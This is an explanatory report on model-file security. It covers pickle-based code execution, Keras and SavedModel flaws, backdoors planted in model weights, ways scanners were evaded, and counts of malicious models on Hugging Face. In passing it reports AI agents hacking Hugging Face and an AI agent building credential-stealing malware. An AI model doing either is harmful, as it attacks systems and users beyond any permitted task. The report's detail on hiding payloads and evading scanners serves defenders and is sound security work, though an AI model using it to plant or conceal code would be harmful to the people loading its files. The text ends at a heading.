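# Government security rules for machine learning model files

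## What is a model file, and why does its format matter for security?

A model file stores all or part of a trained machine learning model so that people can share it and load it again. Some common formats let a file run code on the computer that opens it. Since 2024, several governments have told organisations which formats to use or avoid. Australia's Information Security Manual, for example, has had a control on this since September 2025.

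### The parts of a trained model

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does its task well. Software stores these numbers, called weights, in arrays called tensors. To run the model, a computer also needs the architecture, which specifies how many layers the model has, how large they are and how the input passes through them. A language model also needs a tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The computer also needs configuration files that record the settings and program code that carries out the calculation.

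A model from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub (a site where anyone can download models), usually comes as about a dozen files. The table is based on Hugging Face's documentation. The sizes come from PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files*, which lists the files in a copy of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion weights.

| File | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Four files ending in .safetensors | The weights | 15.0 GB together |
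| model.safetensors.index.json | A list of which tensor is in which weight file | 23.4 KB |
| config.json | Details of the architecture, such as the number of layers | 654 bytes |
| generation_config.json | Settings for generating text | 126 bytes |
| tokenizer.json | The tokeniser's vocabulary | 8.7 MB |
| tokenizer_config.json | Special tokens, maximum input length, chat formatting | 49.7 KB |

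The weights account for about 99.9% of the bytes. The list contains no program code, and the 654 bytes of configuration cannot replace it. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains that config.json does not fully define what a model calculates, and that tensor names are only conventions until code interprets them. That code normally comes from a general library the user has already installed. For an unusual architecture, the repository may include its own Python files, which the library downloads and runs if the user allows it.

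Other formats pack the whole model into one file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish self-contained formats, from which a single command restores a complete model, from formats that hold only weights or only configuration. A weights-only file gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but they point out that part of the risk moves to the architecture code, which the user still has to get from somebody. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends distributing the weights and the Python code separately.

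### Saving and loading

While a model is in use, its tensors and settings are objects in a program's memory, connected by links that work only inside that program. Serialisation turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that can be saved in a file, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Developers routinely do both; *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) mentions saving progress during training, moving a model into production and sharing it with others.

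The security of a model file depends on how the loading program treats its bytes. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts formats into data-based and code-based ones. The specification of a data-based format fixes in advance what a file may contain. A safetensors file, for example, has a short text header that describes each tensor, followed by the tensors' numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file determines which functions the loader calls.

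A code-based format holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loader carries them out. Pickle, the serialisation format built into the Python language, works this way, and its instructions can call any function. This makes pickle convenient for saving almost any Python object, but it also lets whoever writes the file run code of their choice on the computer that loads it, which is known as arbitrary code execution. Similarly, a spreadsheet workbook with macros can delete the user's files, while a plain table of figures that looks identical on the screen cannot.

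Data is harder to tell apart from code in some formats. A file that contains only readable text can still behave like code if the loader treats part of the text as the name of a function to call. Digregorio and colleagues found this in Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text data format.

Specialists also disagree about SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* rates it as inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly execute arbitrary Python. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) groups it with pickle among the formats "designed to include arbitrary code". The second view is the better guide for anyone loading a stranger's file, because TensorFlow's developers describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models, as Digregorio and colleagues note.

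Pickle is still widely used. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites a much higher estimate, about 55% of the models on Hugging Face. Pickle has probably lost ground to safetensors, but the difference between the two figures does not measure the decline, because Qin and colleagues looked only at recent, popular repositories.

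### From the trainer to an agency's server

Training a large model takes a lot of money and computing power, so engineers commonly start from a model someone else has trained. *PickleBall* (2025) put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 1.8 million. By November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, was able to scan 3,273,389 public model repositories there. Reuse on this scale creates a supply chain much like the one for ordinary software. For example, a company might train and publish a language model, a volunteer might adapt it, and a government agency might install the adapted version.

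At the company, staff could alter the files, and so could anyone who has broken into the training machines or slipped code into a library that the training software uses. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, warns in guidance issued with partner agencies from seven other countries that an attacker can add malicious code to a model package during serialisation. The computers used at this stage are attractive targets because a program that reloads a half-trained model may well have access to the training data, the company's cloud accounts and its other models. Google's engineers advise developers to train with a predefined script in an isolated environment and to sign the result, so that recipients can check who released it and whether it has changed since.

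The company then uploads the model to a hub. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that organisations on the hub give each member a role (read, write, contributor or admin). Any member with write access can replace a file, and so can anyone who steals that member's access token, a kind of password for programs. In December 2023 the firm Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to more than 600 accounts belonging to organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The hub's operator is not bound by these roles, and neither would an intruder in the hub's own systems be. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in passing, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that AI agents hacked the platform earlier in 2026. However, storing a file does not run it, and the hub's pickle scanner reads the instructions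 without executing them, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes.

The volunteer might then fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or convert it to another format, then upload the result under a new name. The volunteer, or anyone who controls the volunteer's account or computer, can change anything in the files, and the company's signature does not cover the altered versions. An agency that downloads them under a familiar-sounding name is trusting a person it may know nothing about. Attackers exploit this trust. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found an account offering a "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" model whose files were a program for stealing credentials, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the repositories the same day.

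Converting a file usually involves loading it, so the converter runs the same risk as any other user, and an attack on an automatic conversion service may do far more harm. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts an older case in which researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate Hugging Face's safetensors conversion bot. The bot could propose changes to other people's repositories, so an attacker impersonating it could have replaced models unrelated to the malicious file.

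The agency may install a model with a single command from Hugging Face's library that downloads and loads the configuration, tokeniser and weights, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Gilkarov and Dubin add that some software packages fetch models without notifying the user. Programs that serve a model to many users work in much the same way. One of them, vLLM, reads the files from the hub or a local folder. It sometimes takes the configuration class, which is Python code, from the model's own repository, according to vLLM's *Hugging Face integration*.

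The agency's administrators and anyone else with write access to the folder can now alter the files. People earlier in the chain may still be able to alter them too. Hugging Face lets users request an exact version of a repository, but if an engineer does not do so, the next download may contain different files from those the agency tested.

Code hidden in a model file normally runs with the permissions of the account that loads it. On a server that answers questions about case files, that account can probably read the case files. It may also hold database passwords and be able to send data out over the network. Protect AI's *PAIT TCHST 300*, an entry in a security vendor's catalogue of threats, lists possible results including stolen GitHub and cloud credentials, theft of data and of other models, and tampering with how models behave. An attacker can do this without prior access to the victim's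 system or influence over its settings, and only has to get the file loaded, as in the scenario that Digregorio and colleagues study. PyTorch's developers therefore advise people to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

### Three separate dangers

A downloaded model can do harm in three ways. The file may contain code that runs when it is loaded. The software that reads the file may have a flaw that makes it misbehave when given a malformed file, even if the format cannot contain code. The weights may also produce harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance covers these separately as model serialisation attacks, vulnerabilities in AI software and model poisoning.

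Rules about model file formats are meant to prevent code from running when a file is loaded. A pickle loader is designed to follow instructions in the file, so harmful code can run even if the loader has no bugs, and patching cannot remove the danger. A format that cannot carry instructions removes it for that file, but any Python files in the same repository can still contain harmful code.

A format rule gives some indirect protection against flaws in the reading software, because a simple format needs only a simple reader, with fewer places for mistakes. PyTorch, for example, has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but permits only listed functions and types. In the policy for version 2.6, its developers called this loader secure "to our knowledge" but conceded that it exposed a significantly larger attack surface than safetensors. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via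 Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an advisory GitHub published in January 2026, describes a flaw in this loader that could let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run an attacker's code. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

A format rule does not protect against a backdoor in a model's weights, because converting the model from pickle to safetensors copies the backdoor along with the weights. An agency could comply fully with the rule and still install a model that approves every application containing a certain phrase.

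Attackers can also hide malware among the weights, which the Australian guidance lists separately from poisoning. The malware does nothing until other code extracts and runs it. A format that cannot store executable instructions removes one way to run the malware but does not remove it from the file.

### Law, policy, control and advice

A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can enforce it. A binding policy is a government's instruction to its own departments and agencies, which must follow it even though it is not legislation. A security control is a numbered measure in an official manual that an organisation implements and an assessor can check. Advice is a recommendation that the organisation may decline.

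These categories overlap in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual (September 2026)* contains many controls, but the agency describes it as "considered advice", which is legally binding only when legislation or a lawful direction compels compliance. By contrast, the Protective Security Policy Framework prescribes what government entities must do, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) explains that the framework is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, while companies wholly owned by the Commonwealth need only treat it as better practice. The same control can therefore be optional for a private firm and compulsory for a department, depending on whether a law, direction or policy applies the manual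 to them.

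## How can opening a model file run hidden code?

Python loads a pickle file by carrying out the instructions in it. Two of these instructions are enough to run hidden code, one that finds a Python function and one that calls it.

### A small machine with a stack

*"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, the notes in Python's source code that define the format, describes a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer simulated in software. The machine keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a set of numbered slots for objects that the machine will need later, for example when the same list appears twice inside a larger one. The loader executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The result is the object then on top of the stack.

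Loading plain data takes only instructions that build values and return them. *Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security firm Trail of Bits, traces how the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` is loaded. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, the number 1, the text '2', an empty dictionary (a table of keys and values) and the numbers 3 and 4. The SETITEM instruction moves 3 and 4 into the dictionary. APPENDS then moves everything above the marker into the list, and STOP returns the list.

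The machine has built-in instructions only for Python's basic types. To rebuild anything else, such as a tensor, it has to use Python code from outside the file. This means it can do harm even though it cannot loop, compare values or do arithmetic itself.

The loader finds code with the GLOBAL instruction. The two lines of text after GLOBAL name a module (a unit of Python code) and a function or class in it. The loader imports the module if the program has not already done so, and puts the function or class on the stack. Newer files use STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the two names from the stack. Importing a module runs the code at its top level, so GLOBAL can have effects even if nothing calls the function, as Trail of Bits points out.

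The REDUCE instruction takes a function and a tuple (a fixed list) of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack. BUILD finishes an object that earlier instructions created. If the object's class has a method named `__setstate__`, BUILD calls it with data from the file. Otherwise, it copies the data into the object's attributes.

Specialists list the dangerous instructions differently. Hugging Face names GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) lists GLOBAL, REDUCE and four instructions that create objects from classes, but not STACK_GLOBAL. Neither list includes BUILD, which can also call a method. Checking a file for REDUCE alone could therefore miss other dangerous instructions.

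According to Python's current *pickle* manual page, the format stores only a function's name and module, so the function must already exist on the computer that loads the file. This gives little protection, because Python comes with functions that run any text as code. An attacker can store a whole program as text in the file and have the loader pass it to one of these functions.

### A file that prints a word

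When Python saves an object, it can call a method named `__reduce__` to find out how to rebuild it. The method returns a function and its arguments, and Python writes both into the file. For an ordinary class, calling that function recreates the object. The class below returns the function `print` and the word "hello" instead:

```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello",)
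```

Saving a Greeting object with Python 3.14 produces a 45-byte file. The table shows what happens when someone loads it, except for six MEMOIZE instructions, which copy the top item of the stack into the memo without changing the stack.

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 5 | Reads the version of the format | empty |
| FRAME 34 | Reads the length of the data that follows | empty |
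| SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins' | Adds a piece of text | 'builtins' |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print' | Adds a piece of text | 'builtins', 'print' |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Removes both names and adds the function they refer to | the function print |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello' | Adds a piece of text | the function print, 'hello' |
| TUPLE1 | Turns the top item into a tuple of arguments | the function print, ('hello',) |
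| REDUCE | Removes both items, calls print('hello') and adds the result | None |
| STOP | Removes the top item and returns it | empty |

The word appears on the screen when the REDUCE instruction runs, before loading has finished. Because `print` returns no value, the program that loaded the file receives None, Python's empty value, instead of a Greeting object. The Greeting class does not appear in the file, so the recipient's computer needs only `print`, which is built into Python.

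A recipient who expected a model and got None would probably notice, but the same file can contain instructions that run code and instructions that build a real object. Hugging Face's documentation shows a harmless example in which the file prints a line and then returns exactly the text the recipient wanted. A tampered model can likewise load and work as usual.

A pickle file can run hidden code even when loading it fails with an error. Epler (2002) demonstrated this in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, a post to a Python mailing list. Loading the example pickle created an empty file on the user's computer and then produced an error.

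### Designed to call functions

Pickle can save almost anything because loading a pickle file can call functions. The format's developers could not know what classes other programmers would write, so they let a file rebuild unfamiliar objects by calling a named function with saved arguments. Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, described the result as a known flaw that "moonlights as a powerful feature". The loader cannot distinguish a function that assembles a tensor from one that deletes files, because each is just a name with some arguments.

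Python once tried to distinguish safe functions from unsafe ones. *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, describes a check that the loader made before calling a function. The function had to be marked as safe for unpickling, or a programmer had to have added it to a register of safe functions.

In 2003, Python's creator Guido van Rossum and his fellow developer Tim Peters replaced the check in Python 2.3 with a warning not to unpickle data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source. They wrote in *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) that the check gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had audited the code to prove that an untrusted pickle could not run unwanted functions, and bugs in version 2.2 made the check easy to get round. They argued that people are better off knowing that a format is insecure than trusting one that nobody has examined thoroughly.

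Earlier that month, in *new features for 2.3?* on the developers' mailing list, van Rossum (2003) had called loading such data "insane, and nothing can help us there". But he said he would keep an existing option that lets a program limit which classes a pickle may load. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting relies on the same idea.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A PyTorch checkpoint, which usually has a name ending in .pt or .pth, is a zip archive with a pickle file inside. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives the layout that has been the default since version 1.6:

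| Entry in the archive | Contents |
|---|---|
| data.pkl | A pickle of the saved object, without the tensors' numbers |
| data/0, data/1 and so on | The tensors' numbers, as raw bytes |
| byteorder | The order of the bytes within each number |
| version | A version number that the loader can use |

In a large model, nearly all the bytes are in the data folder, and the loader only copies them into memory. The danger is in data.pkl, which may be tiny by comparison. An attacker can add a few instructions there without changing any weights.

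A harmless data.pkl also contains GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions. For each tensor, the file names a PyTorch function that assembles tensors and passes it the tensor's shape and a reference to its block of numbers. Rejecting every file that calls a function would also reject ordinary checkpoints, so a loader or scanner has to check which functions the file calls.

PyTorch recommends saving only the model's state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each set of weights with its tensor. A file saved this way can still carry hidden code, because PyTorch pickles the state dict too and somebody could alter the data.pkl in the archive. Ohayon and colleagues' claim that such a file carries no danger of code execution is therefore too strong. The protection comes from PyTorch's restricted loader, which is turned on by the `weights_only` setting and has been the default since version 2.6. An older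 version of PyTorch, or a program that switches the setting off, will follow whatever instructions the file contains.

TorchScript, PyTorch's system for running models outside Python, uses a variant of the archive. According to *serialization.md*, a design note in PyTorch's source code, this variant also has a code folder that holds the model's methods and classes as readable .py files. A TorchScript file is therefore plainly a program, and its methods run when somebody uses the model.

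Several other tools have the same problem because they use pickle internally. Many users of scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, save their models with joblib, which adds efficient handling of large arrays to pickle. Dill can save objects that pickle cannot, including functions defined on the spot, whose code it puts in the file. For this reason, Gilkarov and Dubin count PyTorch, joblib and dill files as pickle-based.

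Only some files from NumPy, Python's main array library, use pickle. An ordinary NumPy array holds numbers of a fixed size, and its .npy file contains a short header followed by those numbers. An object array can hold any Python objects, and NumPy pickles them. Both kinds of file end in .npy, so the extension doesn't show whether a file contains pickled objects, which are much riskier to load. Since 2019, NumPy has loaded object arrays only if the user sets `allow_pickle=True`. Hidden code in joblib, dill and NumPy object array files runs during loading, as it does with pickle itself.

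### Keras layers and TensorFlow graphs

A model file can also contain code without using pickle. When Keras saves a text description of a model, it records only the name and settings of each standard layer, because the recipient's copy of Keras already has the code. But a Lambda layer wraps any Python function that the model's developer has written. Keras stores that function in the file as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, and rebuilds the function when somebody loads the model.

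A function stored in a Keras layer runs when data passes through that layer, which may not happen until the model is first used. Restoring the function doesn't run it, but Keras often passes a placeholder input through the layers while rebuilding a model, to work out the size of each layer's output, and this can run the function during loading. It is therefore safest to assume that opening the file is enough to run the function.

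In 2023 the developers of Keras added a setting called `safe_mode`. It is on by default for files in the newer .keras format and makes the loader refuse Lambda layers that contain Python code. Three flaws that came to light in 2025 weakened this protection:

- CVE-2025-1550 (the number is the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) lay in the text description of the layers. An attacker could write the names of other Python functions there, with arguments, and Keras would call them during loading even with `safe_mode` on.
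- CVE-2025-8747 let an attacker get round the repair for that flaw by misusing functions that Keras still trusted.
- CVE-2025-9905 concerned the older .h5 format. Keras accepted the `safe_mode` setting for these files but ignored it without telling the user.

The developers have fixed all three flaws. The first is the most instructive, because blocking Lambda layers did not stop the loader from looking up functions by name. Digregorio and colleagues describe the same weakness when they report that readable text in a Keras file can behave like code. The weakness also resembles the way GLOBAL and REDUCE work together in a pickle.

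TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph, a network of operations through which data flows. Most of the operations are mathematical, such as multiplying two tensors, but TensorFlow also has operations that read or write files on disk. An attacker can add these file operations to the graph of a working model, and they normally run when a program first sends data through that part of the graph. A SavedModel can also include an initialisation step, and file operations placed there run as soon as TensorFlow loads the model.

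This helps explain why specialists disagree about the SavedModel format. A SavedModel graph does not normally contain Python code, so it gives an attacker fewer options than a pickle. However, a graph that reads files can expose passwords. A graph can also lead to arbitrary code execution by overwriting a file that another program later runs. Google, which develops TensorFlow, recommends safetensors for sharing weights alone and GGUF, a common format for language models, for sharing weights with metadata.

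### Twenty-five years of warnings

Python's developers considered this danger before anyone stored neural networks in pickle files. Epler quotes the manual for Python 1.5.2 (1999), which gave the risk of "smuggling Trojan horses into a program" as a reason for leaving code objects out of the format. That precaution was not enough, and Epler adds that people had generally assumed all along that a carefully made pickle could run arbitrary code.

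The Python 2.2 manual advised against unpickling data from doubtful sources, such as a network. One of its footnotes described "a huge security hole" in Python's own module for handling web cookies, which unpickled them by default even though cookie data comes from whoever is visiting the site.

The problem was known about a decade before 2011, the year that both Ohayon and colleagues and Gilkarov and Dubin give for its discovery. In 2011 outsiders learned more about how to exploit it. That March, Made of Bugs' *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), a programmer's blog post, described a project that accepted untrusted pickles over a network. The programmer asked some friends and found that few realised how easy such a service was to attack. A poll of friends is weak evidence, but Slaviero met the same attitude while examining applications. Some developers did not know about the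 problem, and others did not believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles. That August, Slaviero presented the first detailed guide to the attack at Black Hat, a large security conference.

Ten years later, Trail of Bits applied the lesson to machine learning. None of the machine learning libraries it inspected in 2021 limited which functions a pickle could call. The firm published Fickling, a tool that translates a pickle into readable Python without running it, and reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from.

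In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* showed that the code in a pickle can attack the model as well as the computer. In a technique called Sleepy Pickle, the code changes the model in memory as it loads. In one demonstration, the researchers altered a small share of the weights in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The attack increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so it could affect only some users.

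Organisations that rely on isolation can use a sandbox or firewall to stop hidden code from reaching other systems or sending out data. These measures don't stop an altered model from giving bad answers, because the answers leave through the normal channel. Trail of Bits says that the technique leaves no trace on the disk. This is true of the altered weights, which exist only in memory, but the instructions that alter them still have to be in a pickle file, where a careful inspection might find them. Any pickle file that the same program loads can change the model, even if it isn't the model's own file.

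### Why developers kept using it

Developers use pickle for model files mostly because it is convenient. It comes with Python and can save custom objects without further work. A researcher who wants to stop a training run overnight and continue in the morning can save everything with one command. In the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, a respondent said that relying on pickle gave PyTorch robust serialisation that followed Python's standards, but less control. PyTorch's predecessor had a format written from scratch, and the respondent argued that going back to something like it would make the software harder for Python users.

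The alternatives also take more work to use. A pickle can carry the whole model, but with safetensors the sender has to supply the architecture separately. A small team sharing work among colleagues notices that inconvenience immediately, while an attack seems unlikely. The person who chooses the format is also usually not the one harmed if somebody later tampers with the file.

Once a format is the default, old files and old habits keep it in use. Python's developers never change the meaning of a pickle instruction, so a pickle from twenty years ago remains readable. This helps anyone with an archive of models, but it also means no Python update will remove the dangerous instructions. Other software also produces pickles without the user choosing the format. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves training settings as a pickle file called training_args.bin.

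Such files may help to explain a surprising count by Ohayon and colleagues, who found that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Qin and colleagues found that pickle was much rarer among recent, popular repositories. Publishers of popular models have largely moved to safer formats, but pickle remains common among other publishers. In September 2025, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* still described the use of pickle files as a "pervasive security issue".

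## How often are malicious model files found, and what do they do?

Malicious model files are rare on Hugging Face. In the largest academic scan of the hub, researchers found 91 malicious models among 705,991, some of which were harmless tests. Other published counts range from 14 to more than 50,000, mostly because "unsafe", "suspicious" and "malicious" mean different things in different counts.

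### About one model in 7,800

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with the financial technology company Ant Group to scan models from Hugging Face. They copied the models that were openly accessible on 12 July 2024. Their software extracted any code embedded in pickle and Keras files, without running the files, and traced what that code would do. For example, it looked for code that reads details of the user's system and then contacts a server. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

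Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle or a format built on it, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The 91 models made up 0.013% of the 705,991 repositories, or about one in 7,800. Excluding the 133,058 empty repositories raises the rate to about one in 6,300. Among the approximately 363,000 pickle-based models the researchers counted, roughly one in 4,800 was malicious.

An organisation that picked 500 models at random from the whole collection would have had about a 6% chance of getting at least one of the 91. But people mostly download popular models, where the risk seems to be lower. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories. Hugging Face rated 5,840 of them safe, advised caution for 2,998 and called 21 unsafe. Qin and colleagues later tested other scanners on the "unsafe" files and counted every alarm as false.

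The figure of 91 could be too high or too low as a measure of attacks. It includes demonstrations by researchers, which pushes it up. But the software may have missed well-hidden code, and Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test it on. Hugging Face also removes malicious models when people report them, so a scan covers only those still there. These removals may partly explain why the share of malicious uploads seemed to rise in the first half of 2024.

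In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated container and recorded the function calls and system calls. Their tracer flagged 86 files. After reading the records, they judged 14 to be malicious. The other 72 had only opened a network socket on the computer's internal address and closed it again.

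That is one file in about 930, a much higher rate than Zhao and colleagues found, but the two rates are hard to compare because one counts files and the other counts repositories, many of which hold several files. Casey and colleagues also examined 383 random files by hand and found nothing malicious, which they took as a sign that the tracer had missed nothing. The sample is too small to show that, because at a rate of one in 930 it would contain no malicious files about two times in three.

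### Unsafe, suspicious, malicious

In its broadest sense, "unsafe" describes a file's format. Casey and colleagues classed 13,466 of 22,834 model files (59%) as unsafe because they used a format other than safetensors. They then inserted harmless test code into 10,096 files and got it to run, although in some formats it ran only if the victim executed it separately. The experiment shows how many files an attacker could have altered, but not how many had actually been altered.

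Commercial scanners usually search model files for functions that could run code. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Those models amount to 3.7% of the repositories, about 280 times the rate Zhao and colleagues found. The company says it treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions that could run code, including 1,347 that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe.

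A count of model files that contain code is reasonable for a buyer who wants no code in them, but estimating the number of attackers requires knowing what the code does. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models for 2025, with payloads that opened remote access, stole credentials or ran system commands. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models that year. If all 495 were among them, the rate was about one in 2,800.

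| Scan | What was scanned | What the number counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 22,834 model files | Files in any format except safetensors | 13,466 | 59% |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with an "unsafe" or "suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 3.7% |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 models | Models with functions that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 | 0.8% |
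| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | Files judged malicious by hand | 14 | 0.11% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | Models judged malicious, tests included | 91 | 0.013% |

Most of the gap between the large and small numbers comes from ordinary models that use a suspicious-looking function for a legitimate purpose. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. The most common cause was `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of models for detecting objects in images, uses it to fetch a normal part of the model.

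JFrog was launching a competing scanner when it published the 96% figure, so it had a reason to stress other scanners' mistakes. But Zhao and colleagues had already found much the same thing. None of the 3,775 uses of `getattr` they found in models was malicious.

The "suspicious" label is even less specific. Scanners applied it to any model with a Lambda layer, whatever the layer's code did. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with the label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month.

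Later studies can add to the confusion between flagged and malicious models. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The most frequently mentioned was a test model made by Hugging Face. The second was lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which the database flags because its pickle file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues usually call the flagged models "vulnerable", but in one passage they call them "confirmed malicious artifacts". Their study is good evidence that developers ignore warnings, but it does not show that thousands of projects have installed malware.

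### Researchers' tests and real attacks

A model with deliberately hidden code may be a proof of concept, meant to show that an attack would work. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", but it also said that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run. One opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog told a reporter by email that ten of the models were truly malicious, according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

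If the same proportion applied to Zhao and colleagues' 91 models, about nine would be real attacks, or roughly one model in 78,000. This is a rough guess, because the two groups may have judged intent differently.

The figure of about 100 models covered everything JFrog had found up to that point, and the figure of 495 covered a single year, so the increase does not mean that attacks grew fivefold. The hub was also growing quickly. Casey and colleagues counted 555,755 model repositories in March 2024, and *PickleFuzzer* (2026) puts the number of models at 2.7 million in April 2026.

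Scanner companies' own tests have also ended up among the examples of malicious models. In its 2024 article, JFrog said that its research team had uploaded a model from an account called MustEr to show that code could get past Hugging Face's scan. A year later, JFrog described another model from that account, MustEr/vgg16_light, as having "clear malicious intent", although it only opens the Windows calculator. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, part of JFrog's product documentation, lists a third, MustEr/gpt2-elite, as a malicious package that JFrog's software found. Zhao and colleagues also use gpt2-elite as a worked example.

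The payload that researchers most often describe in detail is a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious files, nine of which opened a reverse shell using the same code. The other five looked like experiments. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!".

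Some reverse shells are hard to classify as either attacks or research. JFrog found one, in a model from a new user called baller423, that connected to an address on a South Korean research network. After that account disappeared, JFrog found the same code in models from a user called star23. Zhao and colleagues later counted ten of these, with addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The models carried a label saying they were for research and a warning not to download them, which suggests that someone was testing. But they connected to real servers, which a researcher would not have needed just to show that the attack was possible.

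To find out more, JFrog ran the code on a honeypot, an isolated computer with fake passwords and other bait. The connection worked, but nobody sent a command before it closed a day later.

### The models ReversingLabs found

In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two Hugging Face repositories with a reverse shell in their PyTorch files. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. The firm called the technique "nullifAI" and made it public on 6 February, according to its press release (ReversingLabs, 2025).

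The hidden code was at the beginning of the pickle data. It checked the computer's operating system and then connected to a fixed internet address. The pickle data was broken soon after the hidden code, so loading ended with an error, but only after the code had run. Hugging Face's scanner tried to validate the whole file before checking for dangerous functions, so when it reached the broken part, it reported an error without warning about those functions.

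The files also used a different type of archive from the one PyTorch normally uses. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the scanner missed them. It also meant that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so anyone who used it would have received an error before the hidden code could run. The code would have run only if they had unpacked the archive and loaded the pickle inside it.

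ReversingLabs said the models looked more like a proof of concept than a working campaign. They did not imitate a popular model, and one of the repositories had a name that was almost entirely zeros. The firm reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed its scanner to detect dangerous functions in broken pickle files.

ReversingLabs mentions no victims. The case matters mainly because it showed that a scanner and a loader read the same file differently, which a more careful attacker could have exploited.

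### 244,000 downloads and a script

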